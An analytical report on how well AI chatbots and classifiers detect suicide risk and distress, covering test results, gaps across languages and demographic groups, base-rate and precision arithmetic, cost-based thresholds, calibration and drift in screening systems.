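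A score above 98% on single messages is a poor guide to how a model performs in a real conversation. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.7% to 78%. The two tests used different scenarios and the longer one had stricter criteria, so worse detection doesn't account for the whole drop.

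All these role-play and simulation tests graded chatbots' replies, not the separate classifiers that companies use to trigger banners and alerts. VERA-MH explicitly leaves out pop-ups and referrals to human staff. A chatbot's score on these tests therefore doesn't show whether its banner or parental alert would appear when it should.

### Do safety summaries help?

Safety summaries are meant to capture signs that are worrying only in combination. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots on every platform it tested missed even clear signs of a crisis. It noted that they treat each message independently and fail to recognise when several symptoms together indicate a crisis. OpenAI tested its changes on difficult simulated cases in which the risk became clearer over time, and reported that the rate of safe responses improved.

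| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The row for several conversations applies to the dog question, where the warning sign came two weeks earlier. The gains are substantial, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave the system still failing most of the time.

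The summaries' average score for factual accuracy, 4.34 out of 5 across more than 4,000 evaluations, is also hard to interpret. It could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. The second case would be much more dangerous, since a badly inaccurate summary might record a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan.

OpenAI also found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the feature doesn't make everyday chats worse, but the comparison does not measure how often a summary makes the system treat a harmless request as dangerous.

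### Why finding a disclosure is not the same as reading an emotion

Readers can confirm from a message's text whether it contains a disclosure, but they can only infer the writer's emotion. A perfect crisis detector would flag "I've put my affairs in order and I'll be dead by Sunday. I feel calm about it" and ignore "My cat died and I haven't stopped crying", while a perfect distress detector would flag only the second message.

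Some crises are not emotional states. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test with labels from clinicians, includes domestic violence, rape and child abuse among the situations that models should flag. A model can recognise a report of any of these without inferring how the person feels.

The experts' disagreements in *Between Help and Harm* fit this distinction. They rarely confused suicidal ideation with anything else, but they often disagreed about anxiety crises, the category defined most directly by a feeling. Part of that disagreement may have been about severity, since two experts can agree that someone is anxious and still differ on whether it amounts to a crisis. But a safeguard for "acute distress" depends on that same judgement. Disagreement is greater between readers and the writers themselves. In Li and colleagues' study, readers identified less than a third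 of the emotions that writers said their posts expressed.

If people who disclose suicidal intent are nearly always distressed, a crisis detector may well have good precision for distress. But its recall would be very poor, because most people who are grieving, lonely or frightened aren't suicidal and will never say that they are. Testing a system on suicidal statements therefore doesn't show that it can identify acute distress, let alone a "sensitive and emotional" conversation.

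The distinction becomes less clear as disclosures become less direct. Under the taxonomy's definition of suicidal ideation, the thoughts may appear as "hopelessness", which is itself an emotion. To recognise a hint, a model has to infer the person's state of mind from their choice of words, much as an emotion classifier does. The chatbots in the role plays also did worst on indirect disclosures. Good results on explicit statements are therefore limited evidence that models can detect hidden crises, and even weaker evidence that they can recognise emotions in general.

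### People who disclose nothing

The strongest argument for inferring emotion is that some people in danger never reveal it. As an invented example, suppose 100 users are at serious risk and 60 of them say so, directly or indirectly. A classifier that catches 57 of those 60 has a recall of 0.95 for disclosures but only 0.57 for people in danger. A test set made up of disclosures would omit the other 40, whose messages look like everyone else's.

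Asking people directly doesn't entirely solve the problem, because even trained clinicians who ask the right questions miss some of the danger. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* describes a study of clinicians who used structured questions about suicidal thoughts, behaviour and intent. It measured how often their assessments ranked a patient who attempted suicide within 90 days above one who did not, which guessing would get right half the time. The clinicians were right 77% of the time for outpatients, 64% for inpatients and 60% in emergency departments. Statistical models that used all 87 recorded details of the assessments raised these figures to 87%, 79% and 76%. The figures don't show how many people conceal a crisis, since some of the patients the clinicians missed may have hidden their intentions and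 others may have become suicidal only later.

Emotion inference could help identify users who don't disclose a crisis if their tone or word choice revealed it, but the evidence for this is weakest for these users. Bagdon and colleagues found that writers often leave out negative feelings, and someone determined to hide a plan has a strong reason to sound normal. A system could compensate by flagging anyone who seems sad, but it would also flag a great many people who are in no danger.

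Unlike a background classifier, a chatbot can ask clarifying questions about a possible sign of risk, and VERA-MH grades chatbots on whether they do. Asking the person giving away a dog "Is everything all right?" could reveal something that no analysis of the original sentence would. The person may also answer that everything is fine. When a simulated user in VERA-MH denies having suicidal thoughts, Belli and colleagues no longer grade the chatbot on whether it guides that user to human care. This is a reasonable scoring rule, but a real user's denial may be false.

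## How errors differ between languages, cultures and groups

A good average score can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a crisis classifier screens two groups of 10,000 people, and 15 people in each group are at serious risk. Its recall, the share of at-risk people it flags, is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, so on average it misses 1.5 people in the first and 6 in the second. An at-risk person in the second group is four times as likely to be missed. If the first group were ten times larger, with 150 people at risk, overall recall would be 87%, even though recall in the second group would still be 60%.

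A gap like this can have four causes:

- The groups express distress differently, so the signs a model has learned are less common in one of them.
- Annotators misread people in one group, and the model learns their mistakes.
- The training data contain few examples from one group.
- Both groups share a threshold, but real cases in one group tend to get lower scores.

The causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. Collecting more examples won't help if annotators keep mislabelling them, and moving the threshold won't help if the model can't tell the cases apart. Annotators seem to have a fairly small effect on average, since people who shared a writer's age group, gender and race labelled posts only slightly better than people who didn't. There is more evidence on the other three causes.

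### Depression, race and the word "I"

Psychologists have often treated frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" as a sign of depression. According to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman suggested that the link, though weak, was about equally strong across ages, genders, and written and spoken language. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also held for both Black and White Americans. They collected Facebook status updates and questionnaires about depression symptoms from 868 people, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each half.

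White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often. Black participants used the word more often overall, but their use of it did not vary with depression. Five negative themes, including self-criticism and despair, also varied with depression only among White participants. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores.

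| Model trained on | Correlation for White participants | Correlation for Black participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The second model did better for White participants than for Black ones, which suggests that a shortage of Black people's posts in the training data was not the only problem. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in severity, so neither model would be any use for screening Black users. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice.

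De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the result may have more to do with Facebook. Status updates are public, many people avoid disclosing mental illness publicly, and Black people who face prejudice have another reason to keep it private. De Freitas added that the posts give little context, that newer models might understand them better, and that Black Americans differ considerably from one another. This seems more plausible than the idea that depression leaves no trace in a whole group's language, and it suggests the gap could be smaller in private conversations with a chatbot.

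Later evidence is consistent with that but very limited. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews rather than public posts. An older model, Mental-RoBERTa, correctly identified 71% of the White participants with depression, 46% of the Black ones and none of the Hispanic ones. GPT-4o-mini did best for Black participants, with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White ones. However, only nine Black and three Hispanic participants had depression, so a few people could have produced either pattern.

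The "I" marker also failed in a study of Korean speech. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression. This may be because Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun, or because all the participants had bipolar disorder.

### Emotion labels in more than 30 languages

The broadest comparison of languages comes from *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a set of nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers labelled each text with the emotions they thought most people would attribute to its author. The researchers tested five open language models with eight labelled examples in the prompt. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition they then ran on an expanded collection, where teams could train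 systems on thousands of examples. The table shows the best macro-F1 for some of the languages.

| Language | Source of the texts | Best model with eight examples | Best competition system |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Russian | Social media | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| English | Social media | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Hausa | News and social media | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| German | Social media | 0.59 | 0.74 |
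| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | News | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | News and social media | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Emakhuwa | News and social media | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The gaps are very large, but the rows also differ in how the texts were collected and labelled. The Hindi annotators made up emotional sentences on a given topic, and close to 80% of the Hindi test texts have only one label, which makes them easier to classify. The Yoruba texts came from the news, where writers express their own feelings less often. Each English text had between five and 30 annotators, while each Swahili text had three. German scored slightly below Hausa in the competition, although far more German text is available for training models.

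The fairest comparison is between Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of northern Mozambique, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones and have nearly the same content. The best competition score was 0.55 in Portuguese and 0.33 in Emakhuwa, and the best score with eight examples was half as high in Emakhuwa. Some of the emotion may have been lost in translation, but it is more likely that the models were trained on very little Emakhuwa.

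A shortage of labelled examples can't explain all of the gap, because Swahili had 3,307 training texts in the competition and English had only 2,768. The important difference is probably in pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text, mostly in a few languages. The models also tended to do better with instructions in English, even for texts in other languages.

Scores also differ between varieties of one language. The best competition system scored 0.68 on Brazilian Portuguese and 0.55 on Mozambican Portuguese. It scored 0.82 on English, but only 0.67 on Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. The texts came from different sources, so these comparisons are only rough. But a company can't assume that a system tested on standard English works equally well for everyone who writes some form of English.

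Muhammad and colleagues warn against using systems built on their data for critical decisions about individuals, such as in healthcare, without expert supervision. The warning is sensible even for Hindi, because a high score means only that a system agrees with local readers.

### Crisis detection outside English

Large language models can recognise suicidal statements well in several languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on social media posts about depression and suicidal thoughts. For suicidal thoughts, the best F1 scores were 0.95 in Thai and Portuguese, 0.92 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, reached only 0.67 in Portuguese and 0.31 in Spanish. This is worrying for background screening, where companies have good reason to prefer small, cheap models. The study had no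 English dataset, so it can't show how much worse the models are outside English.

The best system in *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models* had an accuracy of about 83% on posts in Amharic, which is spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Labeling every post "not suicidal" would have given an accuracy of 63%.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real calls to Lebanon's suicide prevention helpline, using both Arabic transcripts and English translations. Operators asked callers standard questions about suicide, and a call counted as high risk if the caller had thought about a method, intended to act or had a plan. Without extra training, a model specialised in Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set, while a general model found 11 in translation. After training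 on 237 of the helpline's calls, the Arabic model found 12 and the general model found 16.

These comparisons use a different model for each language, but Ma and colleagues also trained each model on both versions. The general model found 10 of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic and 16 in English, while the Arabic-specialised model found 12 in each language. The disadvantage for Arabic therefore depends on the model. The small number of high-risk calls also makes recall very uncertain. It could plausibly be between 44% and 84% for the best Arabic system, and between 67% and 97% for the best English one.

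The study helps distinguish a system that cannot recognise high-risk calls from one whose threshold is badly set. Before training, the Arabic model ranked a high-risk call above another call only 59% of the time, little better than guessing, so changing its threshold would not have fixed it. After training, the figure was 91% for the best Arabic system and 93% for the best English one. Because the two systems ranked calls almost equally well, the Arabic system probably missed more high-risk calls mainly because its threshold for answering "yes" was higher. A lower threshold might have caught some of them, but with more false alarms.

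A model can also score the same content differently in different languages. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave two models a message from a friend who had no energy and found it hard to concentrate. The models rated how depressed the friend was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 68.2 when the exchange was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 62.9 in English and gave exactly 40 all 200 times in Chinese. A system that flagged DeepSeek-V3 ratings above 50 would nearly always flag the English speaker and never the Chinese speaker. The experiment used only one message, and GPT-4o's results show that a large gap is not inevitable.

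### Translation and idioms of distress

Translating everything into English before classifying it worked well for the Lebanese calls, but scores generally fell when Raihan and colleagues translated posts into English and back again. But the size of the reported loss is hard to trust. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06 on each of the eight datasets. Translation errors should vary more than that between Arabic, Thai and Spanish, and the researchers themselves write that Spanish and Arabic lost more than other languages.

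Translation can also fail completely. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that translation performance collapsed for Ganda and Tigrinya, two African languages, on messages about disasters and other crises. A distress classifier that relied on such a translation would receive little usable text.

Even a correct translation may miss an idiom of distress, a culture's usual way of describing suffering. In Zimbabwe, for example, Shona speakers may say they have *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". The phrase sounds like a mild complaint when translated literally, but it can describe anxiety or depression. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) also found that language models struggle with indirect hints of suicidal thoughts, so an unfamiliar idiom is likely to be harder still. Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem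 in Lebanon, where the best models were worse at identifying milder suicidal thoughts than concrete plans. Callers talked about plans directly, while the language of milder thoughts overlapped with that of general distress.

### Voice, sex, age and disability

Studies conflict on whether voice systems perform worse for men or for women. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) reports two sets of results for each of four training methods. For anger, the system scored higher on women in five of the eight results and higher on men in three, with gaps of up to 16 points in each direction. For sadness, the results split evenly, with gaps of up to 20 points. The disadvantaged group changes with the emotion, the training method and the data, so a company can't correct for sex with one fixed adjustment. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, also found indications of gender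 bias in emotion models built on the speech encoders HuBERT and WavLM.

Age may matter more than sex, at least for what people say aloud. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven fairly old language models on automatic transcripts of speech from people with a history of major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. The models classified each person's symptoms as more severe or milder. Training and testing on equal numbers of men and women made no statistically significant difference for any model. Balancing the age groups made a significant difference for one model, and balancing both age and sex made one for six.

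The same study found that performance was generally highest in English, followed by Spanish and Dutch. But when the researchers balanced the data only by severity, Spanish scored highest (0.76, against 0.69 for English). Each test contained only about 31 recordings, so one extra mistake could change a score by about 0.03. Performance seems to vary with age and language, but these results can't reliably show which group fares worst.

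Transcription can add its own errors. Perez-Toro and colleagues cite word error rates of about 2.6% for English and 5.3% for Spanish with versions of the software they used. Those rates are for clean recordings of people reading aloud, and a strong accent or a distressed voice could raise them considerably.

Datasets rarely record whether a speaker has a condition that affects speech, so errors for disabled people are hard to measure. Parkinson's disease can make speech quieter and flatter, a stammer can add pauses, and some autistic people speak with an unusual rhythm or melody. A model trained mostly on other speakers could mistake any of these features for an emotion. Before a company uses voice to trigger an intervention, it should test the system on people with these conditions and ask them how they feel.

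### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

People might expect a fair system's flags to be equally likely to be right in every group, and its error rates to be the same in every group. An imperfect system generally can't meet both standards if the condition is more common in one group than in another. As a hypothetical example, a classifier has 80% recall in each of two groups and wrongly flags 1% of non-cases in each.

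| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real cases | 200 | 50 |
| Real cases flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Other people flagged | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is more than twice as likely to be right in Group A. To raise precision in Group B to 62% without losing recall, the system could wrongly flag only about 25 people, or 0.25% of the non-cases. The error rates would then be unequal. In general, if *b* is the base rate:

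*share of non-cases flagged = recall × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision*

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different values of *b*, the left-hand side must differ. Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. The same conflict arises with calibrated scores. Each group's average score equals its base rate, so scores are higher on average in the group with the higher base rate, and a shared threshold will usually produce different error rates.

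The conflict does not arise when the system makes no mistakes or when the groups have equal base rates. The two groups at the start of this section each had 15 cases in 10,000 people, so the conflict would not justify the gap between 90% and 60% recall.

Junias and colleagues' results show that a fairness score based only on recall can miss other differences between groups. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini received three labelled examples and an instruction to treat people equally. Its fairness score was a perfect 1.00 because its recall for depression was 0.76 for both men and women. Its precision, however, was 0.36 for men and 0.66 for women. Depression was less common among the men, which lowers precision, but the model also had a higher false positive rate for men. Its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 38% of the men without depression, compared with 22% of the women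 without depression.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can train a model to treat groups more equally. Junias and colleagues tried two ways with Mental-RoBERTa. The first penalised the model for errors on whichever group it was serving worst. Recall rose from 0% to 88% for Hispanic participants and from 46% to 74% for Black participants, but fell from 71% to 63% for White participants. Only about a quarter of the flags for Hispanic participants were correct. The second method penalised differences between groups and raised recall to between 98% and 100% in all three, but it did so by flagging nearly everyone, including roughly 85% of the people without depression.

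A separate threshold for each group is simpler and works well if the model ranks people correctly but gives one group lower scores. Language is the easiest case, because a system can usually detect it from the message. For race or disability, a company would have to ask users for sensitive information or guess it, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. Lower thresholds also produce more false flags. In the opening example, raising recall in the second group from 60% to 90% would find 4.5 more people. If that took 300 extra flags (an invented figure), the company would handle about 67 extra flags for each additional person found.

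These thresholds are also hard to choose because crises are rare. If a test identifies 9 of the 15 people at risk in a sample, its measured recall is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 80%. To set a threshold confidently for a small group, a company would need to combine data from many more users or over a longer period.

A personal baseline avoids group labels by comparing people with their own past behaviour. It could avoid misreading someone who often jokes about death. But it requires storing more data, and it would be useless for new users, who have no history to compare against. It could also treat lasting distress as normal. Someone who was already severely depressed when they opened their account might never show a change.

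Local data produced the clearest improvement in Lebanon, where the Arabic model went from finding none of the high-risk calls to finding two-thirds. Obtaining the data took a lot of work. The helpline already had trained operators who assessed callers, and the researchers set up a way to transcribe calls and remove names on site so that no recordings had to leave. Of 987 transcripts, only 383 calls had usable labels and complete translations. Even this much effort may not be enough, because Rai and colleagues found that training on Black participants' own posts did not help. A company should therefore check on a small sample whether people's messages reveal the distress they report privately before it pays to collect thousands more.

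## How a score becomes a decision

Someone has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before the system acts. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Acting on every suspicion would also be a problem, because real crises are so rare that even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags.

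### How rare the cases are

The main public figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are lower, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit signs, and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week (Dawn, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, 2025).

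OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. In a footnote, it added that useful recall means having "to tolerate some false positives", and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### The arithmetic for 100,000 users

At a base rate of 0.15%, 150 of 100,000 users are real cases. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It flags 135 of the 150 and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, which is about 999 people. Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are right, a precision of 12%.

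Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 13% even if the classifier caught all 150 cases. Raising specificity to 99.9%, however, would cut the false flags to about 100 and raise precision to 57%. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05% (OpenAI's estimate for suicidal messages) | 4% | 31% |
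| 0.07% (users with possible psychosis or mania) | 6% | 39% |
| 0.15% (users with explicit suicidal indicators) | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so precision measured on a test set can be very misleading. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a precision of 0.875 for suicide, with a recall of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.978. About 14% of the test conversations were real cases. If the base rate were 0.15%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 6%.

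That 6% may be too low, because much of what people type to a chatbot is about recipes or spreadsheets and is easy to classify correctly. Specificity could therefore be higher in ordinary use than on a test set full of difficult conversations, so developers have to measure it on real traffic. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of posts from crisis forums, cautions that its sample can't show how many alerts a working system would send or how many would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates when the true rate is uncertain.

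Stamatis and colleagues tested the language model judge used in the audit on real traffic from the mental health chatbot Ash. In a blinded review, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicide or self-harm risk in six, a base rate of 1%. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its recall was 100%, its precision 55% and its specificity 99.2%. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 15% on a service with a base rate of 0.15%. The recall figure is much less certain because it rests on only six cases, and the true value could be as low as 54%.

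### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose a person now reads every flagged conversation and forwards 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones (both rates are invented). The table shows the result for both classifiers.

| Per 100,000 users | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% specificity | 135 | 999 | 12% | 90% |
| 99% specificity, then review | 108 | 100 | 52% | 72% |
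| 99.9% specificity | 135 | 100 | 57% | 90% |
| 99.9% specificity, then review | 108 | 10 | 92% | 72% |

In the first case, review raises precision from 12% to 52% but lowers recall to 72%. The classifier misses 15 of the 150 people, so the reviewer never sees them, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses another 27, leaving 42 with no alert. The second classifier achieves slightly better precision without a reviewer and avoids those 27 wrongful dismissals.

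Reviewing every flag would also take a lot of staff. Across 800 million weekly users, the first classifier would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each reviewer could read 500 conversations a week, the company would need about 18,000 reviewers. That is a good reason to send reviewers only the highest-scoring conversations, or to reserve human review for a few serious interventions, such as the message ChatGPT can send to a trusted contact.

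In the Ash audit, the threshold for flagging a conversation affected how often clinicians confirmed a risk. They confirmed one in 16% of the conversations they read when one flag from the judge's four runs was enough, and in 51% when three were required. Two clinicians gave the same answer in 332 of 343 cases.

The second stage can also be a larger AI model. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious. Putting a small classifier in front of a language model judge raised precision from 0.80 to 0.86, lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.76, and reduced the number of cases the judge processed by 73%.

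### Why the flag rate is not the base rate

The first classifier flags 1.13% of users, although only 0.15% are real cases. Anyone who took the flag rate for the base rate would overestimate the number of people at risk more than sevenfold. The two are related as follows, where *b* is the base rate:

*flag rate = recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)*

Solving for *b* gives:

*b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)*

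Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. With the numbers above, it gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0015, which is the correct 0.15%.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. The same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.04% if the classifier's specificity were really 98.9%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. OpenAI did not publish the recall and specificity behind its 0.15% or say whether it had made such a correction, so the true share could be well above or below that figure.

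Pinterest faces the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags false. They therefore write their AI labeller's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

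A flag rate can also be too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer transactions and reported none in one set. A rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common the defects are. An alert rate is also different from recall. ChatGPT sent two parental alerts across 450 prompts in Common Sense Media's test, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), though OpenAI disputed the findings. Calculating recall would require knowing how many of the 450 prompts warranted an alert.

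### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a case is real. If the system acts, it does unnecessary harm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is better when:

*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)*

C_miss is the benefit lost by not acting. It is usually smaller than the whole harm of the crisis, because the intervention might not have prevented the crisis. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. It puts the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer and 15% if they detect it, so the lost benefit is 80. It puts the harm of unnecessary surgery at 5. The threshold is therefore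 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%, which accepts up to 16 unnecessary operations to find one cancer. Minimizing the number of errors would have set the threshold at 31%, because that method treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

The same reasoning gives very different thresholds for a helpline banner and a call to police. Suppose an unnecessary banner causes 1 unit of harm through annoyance, and showing one to a person in danger has an expected benefit of 99 units. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. A police visit may save someone whom a banner would not, so suppose its expected benefit is 200 units. But officers arriving at the home of someone who was never in danger could do serious harm, say 300 units. The threshold is then 300 ÷ (300 + 200), or 60%. All these values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but it's hard to think of plausible ones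 that would justify the same threshold for both actions.

If the classifier gives only a yes or a no, the probability that a flagged user is a real case is the precision. The first classifier's precision is 12%, which is enough to justify a banner but not a call to police. Human review raises it to 52%, still below the 60% required for a call. The stricter classifier with review reaches 92%, which would be enough. When a classifier gives scores, precision is the average probability across everyone it flags, so a group with 12% precision can include people whose own probability is 1%.

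How much weight each kind of error gets also depends on who is judging. A company may worry most about lawsuits over missed suicides, while a user may worry more about a stranger reading the conversation. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to weigh errors differently, and that the patients' view matters more. In practice, the threshold often depends on staffing too. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, health systems choose thresholds for suicide risk partly by how many patients they can help and how well the intervention works.

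### Why the scores need calibration

The threshold formula works only if a score of 0.60 really means a 60% chance. Often it doesn't, because developers train classifiers on data with far more crises than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training messages are crises and the scores are perfectly calibrated for that mixture. A score of 0.90 then means odds of 9 to 1. On a service where 0.15% of cases are real, the odds fall to 9 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.9985, which is a probability of about 1.3%. To reach an actual probability of 60%, the score would have to be about 0.999. (This assumes that the crises and the other messages each resemble those in the training data.)

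In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) trained models on hospital records from Maryland and tested them on a group in which about 1 patient in 436 had died by suicide. They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A model trained on equal numbers of suicides and other patients found 79% of the suicides, with a precision of 1.4%. A model trained on the real proportions found only 14%, with a precision of 71%. The two models ranked patients almost equally well, so most of the difference came from what a score of 0.5 meant in each.

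Developers can recalibrate a model by grouping cases with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of its group that turn out to be real. Finding enough real cases is difficult, because a random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users would contain about 15. Dobi and colleagues address a similar shortage by sampling high-risk content more heavily, then weighting each item to correct for the oversampling.

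Calibration errors tend to matter most at the highest scores, because those are the ones systems act on. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had checked calibration for only 15 of 167 models. One group of models that did well overall still overestimated the risk of suicide two- to fourfold for the top 0.5% of patients. Another model was very badly calibrated in two studies, though recalibrating it helped in one of them.

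Language models used as judges can be harder to calibrate. The judge in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* output only yes or no, so the study could not report its calibration. The study's two small classifiers gave probabilities, which differed from the observed rates by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. That error is modest for a common behaviour but about 30 times the base rate of suicidal users on ChatGPT.

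### Repeated screening and drift

A system that checks every message has many chances to make a mistake about the same person. With a specificity of 99.9% per message, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 messages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Among 100,000 users who each send 100 messages, roughly 9,500 would get a false flag. To keep that share to 1%, specificity per message would have to be about 99.99%.

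This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. One crime novelist may set off dozens of false flags while most users set off none, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged than the calculation suggests. Scoring every message also gives the system more chances to notice a person in danger. Still, a company that sends alerts about people should report specificity per person, not per message.

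Screening the same text repeatedly and requiring the runs to agree has a similar effect. In the September audit of Ash, the judge flagged 576 conversations, but only 258 of them in three or more runs. The other 318 included no confirmed case in which the user didn't get crisis resources. Requiring at least three flags would therefore have cut the number of flagged conversations by more than half without missing any confirmed failures.

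Drift is a gradual change in a system's accuracy after launch, as slang changes, new kinds of users arrive, and companies update their models. Small changes matter when cases are rare. If specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.8%, false flags double and precision falls from 57% to 40%, although overall accuracy barely changes.

A rise in flags could mean that more people are in danger or that the classifier has become worse. Dobi and colleagues treat an unexpected rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the ones that affect the estimate most. They also keep comparing the AI's labels with human ones on a random sample. A chatbot company could do the same, though it would have to let people read some conversations that the classifier had not flagged.

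### What suicide-risk prediction research found

Medical researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide, and their experience with low precision is useful here. *Suicide risk assessment*, a June 2026 review, describes how Joseph Franklin and colleagues analysed 365 long-term studies and found that any single risk factor predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. However, clinicians and machine learning models use many factors together.

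*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The models had a specificity of 91% to 95% and a recall of 45% to 82%, but their precision was only 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. In the more realistic studies, which followed whole groups of patients, the models missed more than half the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

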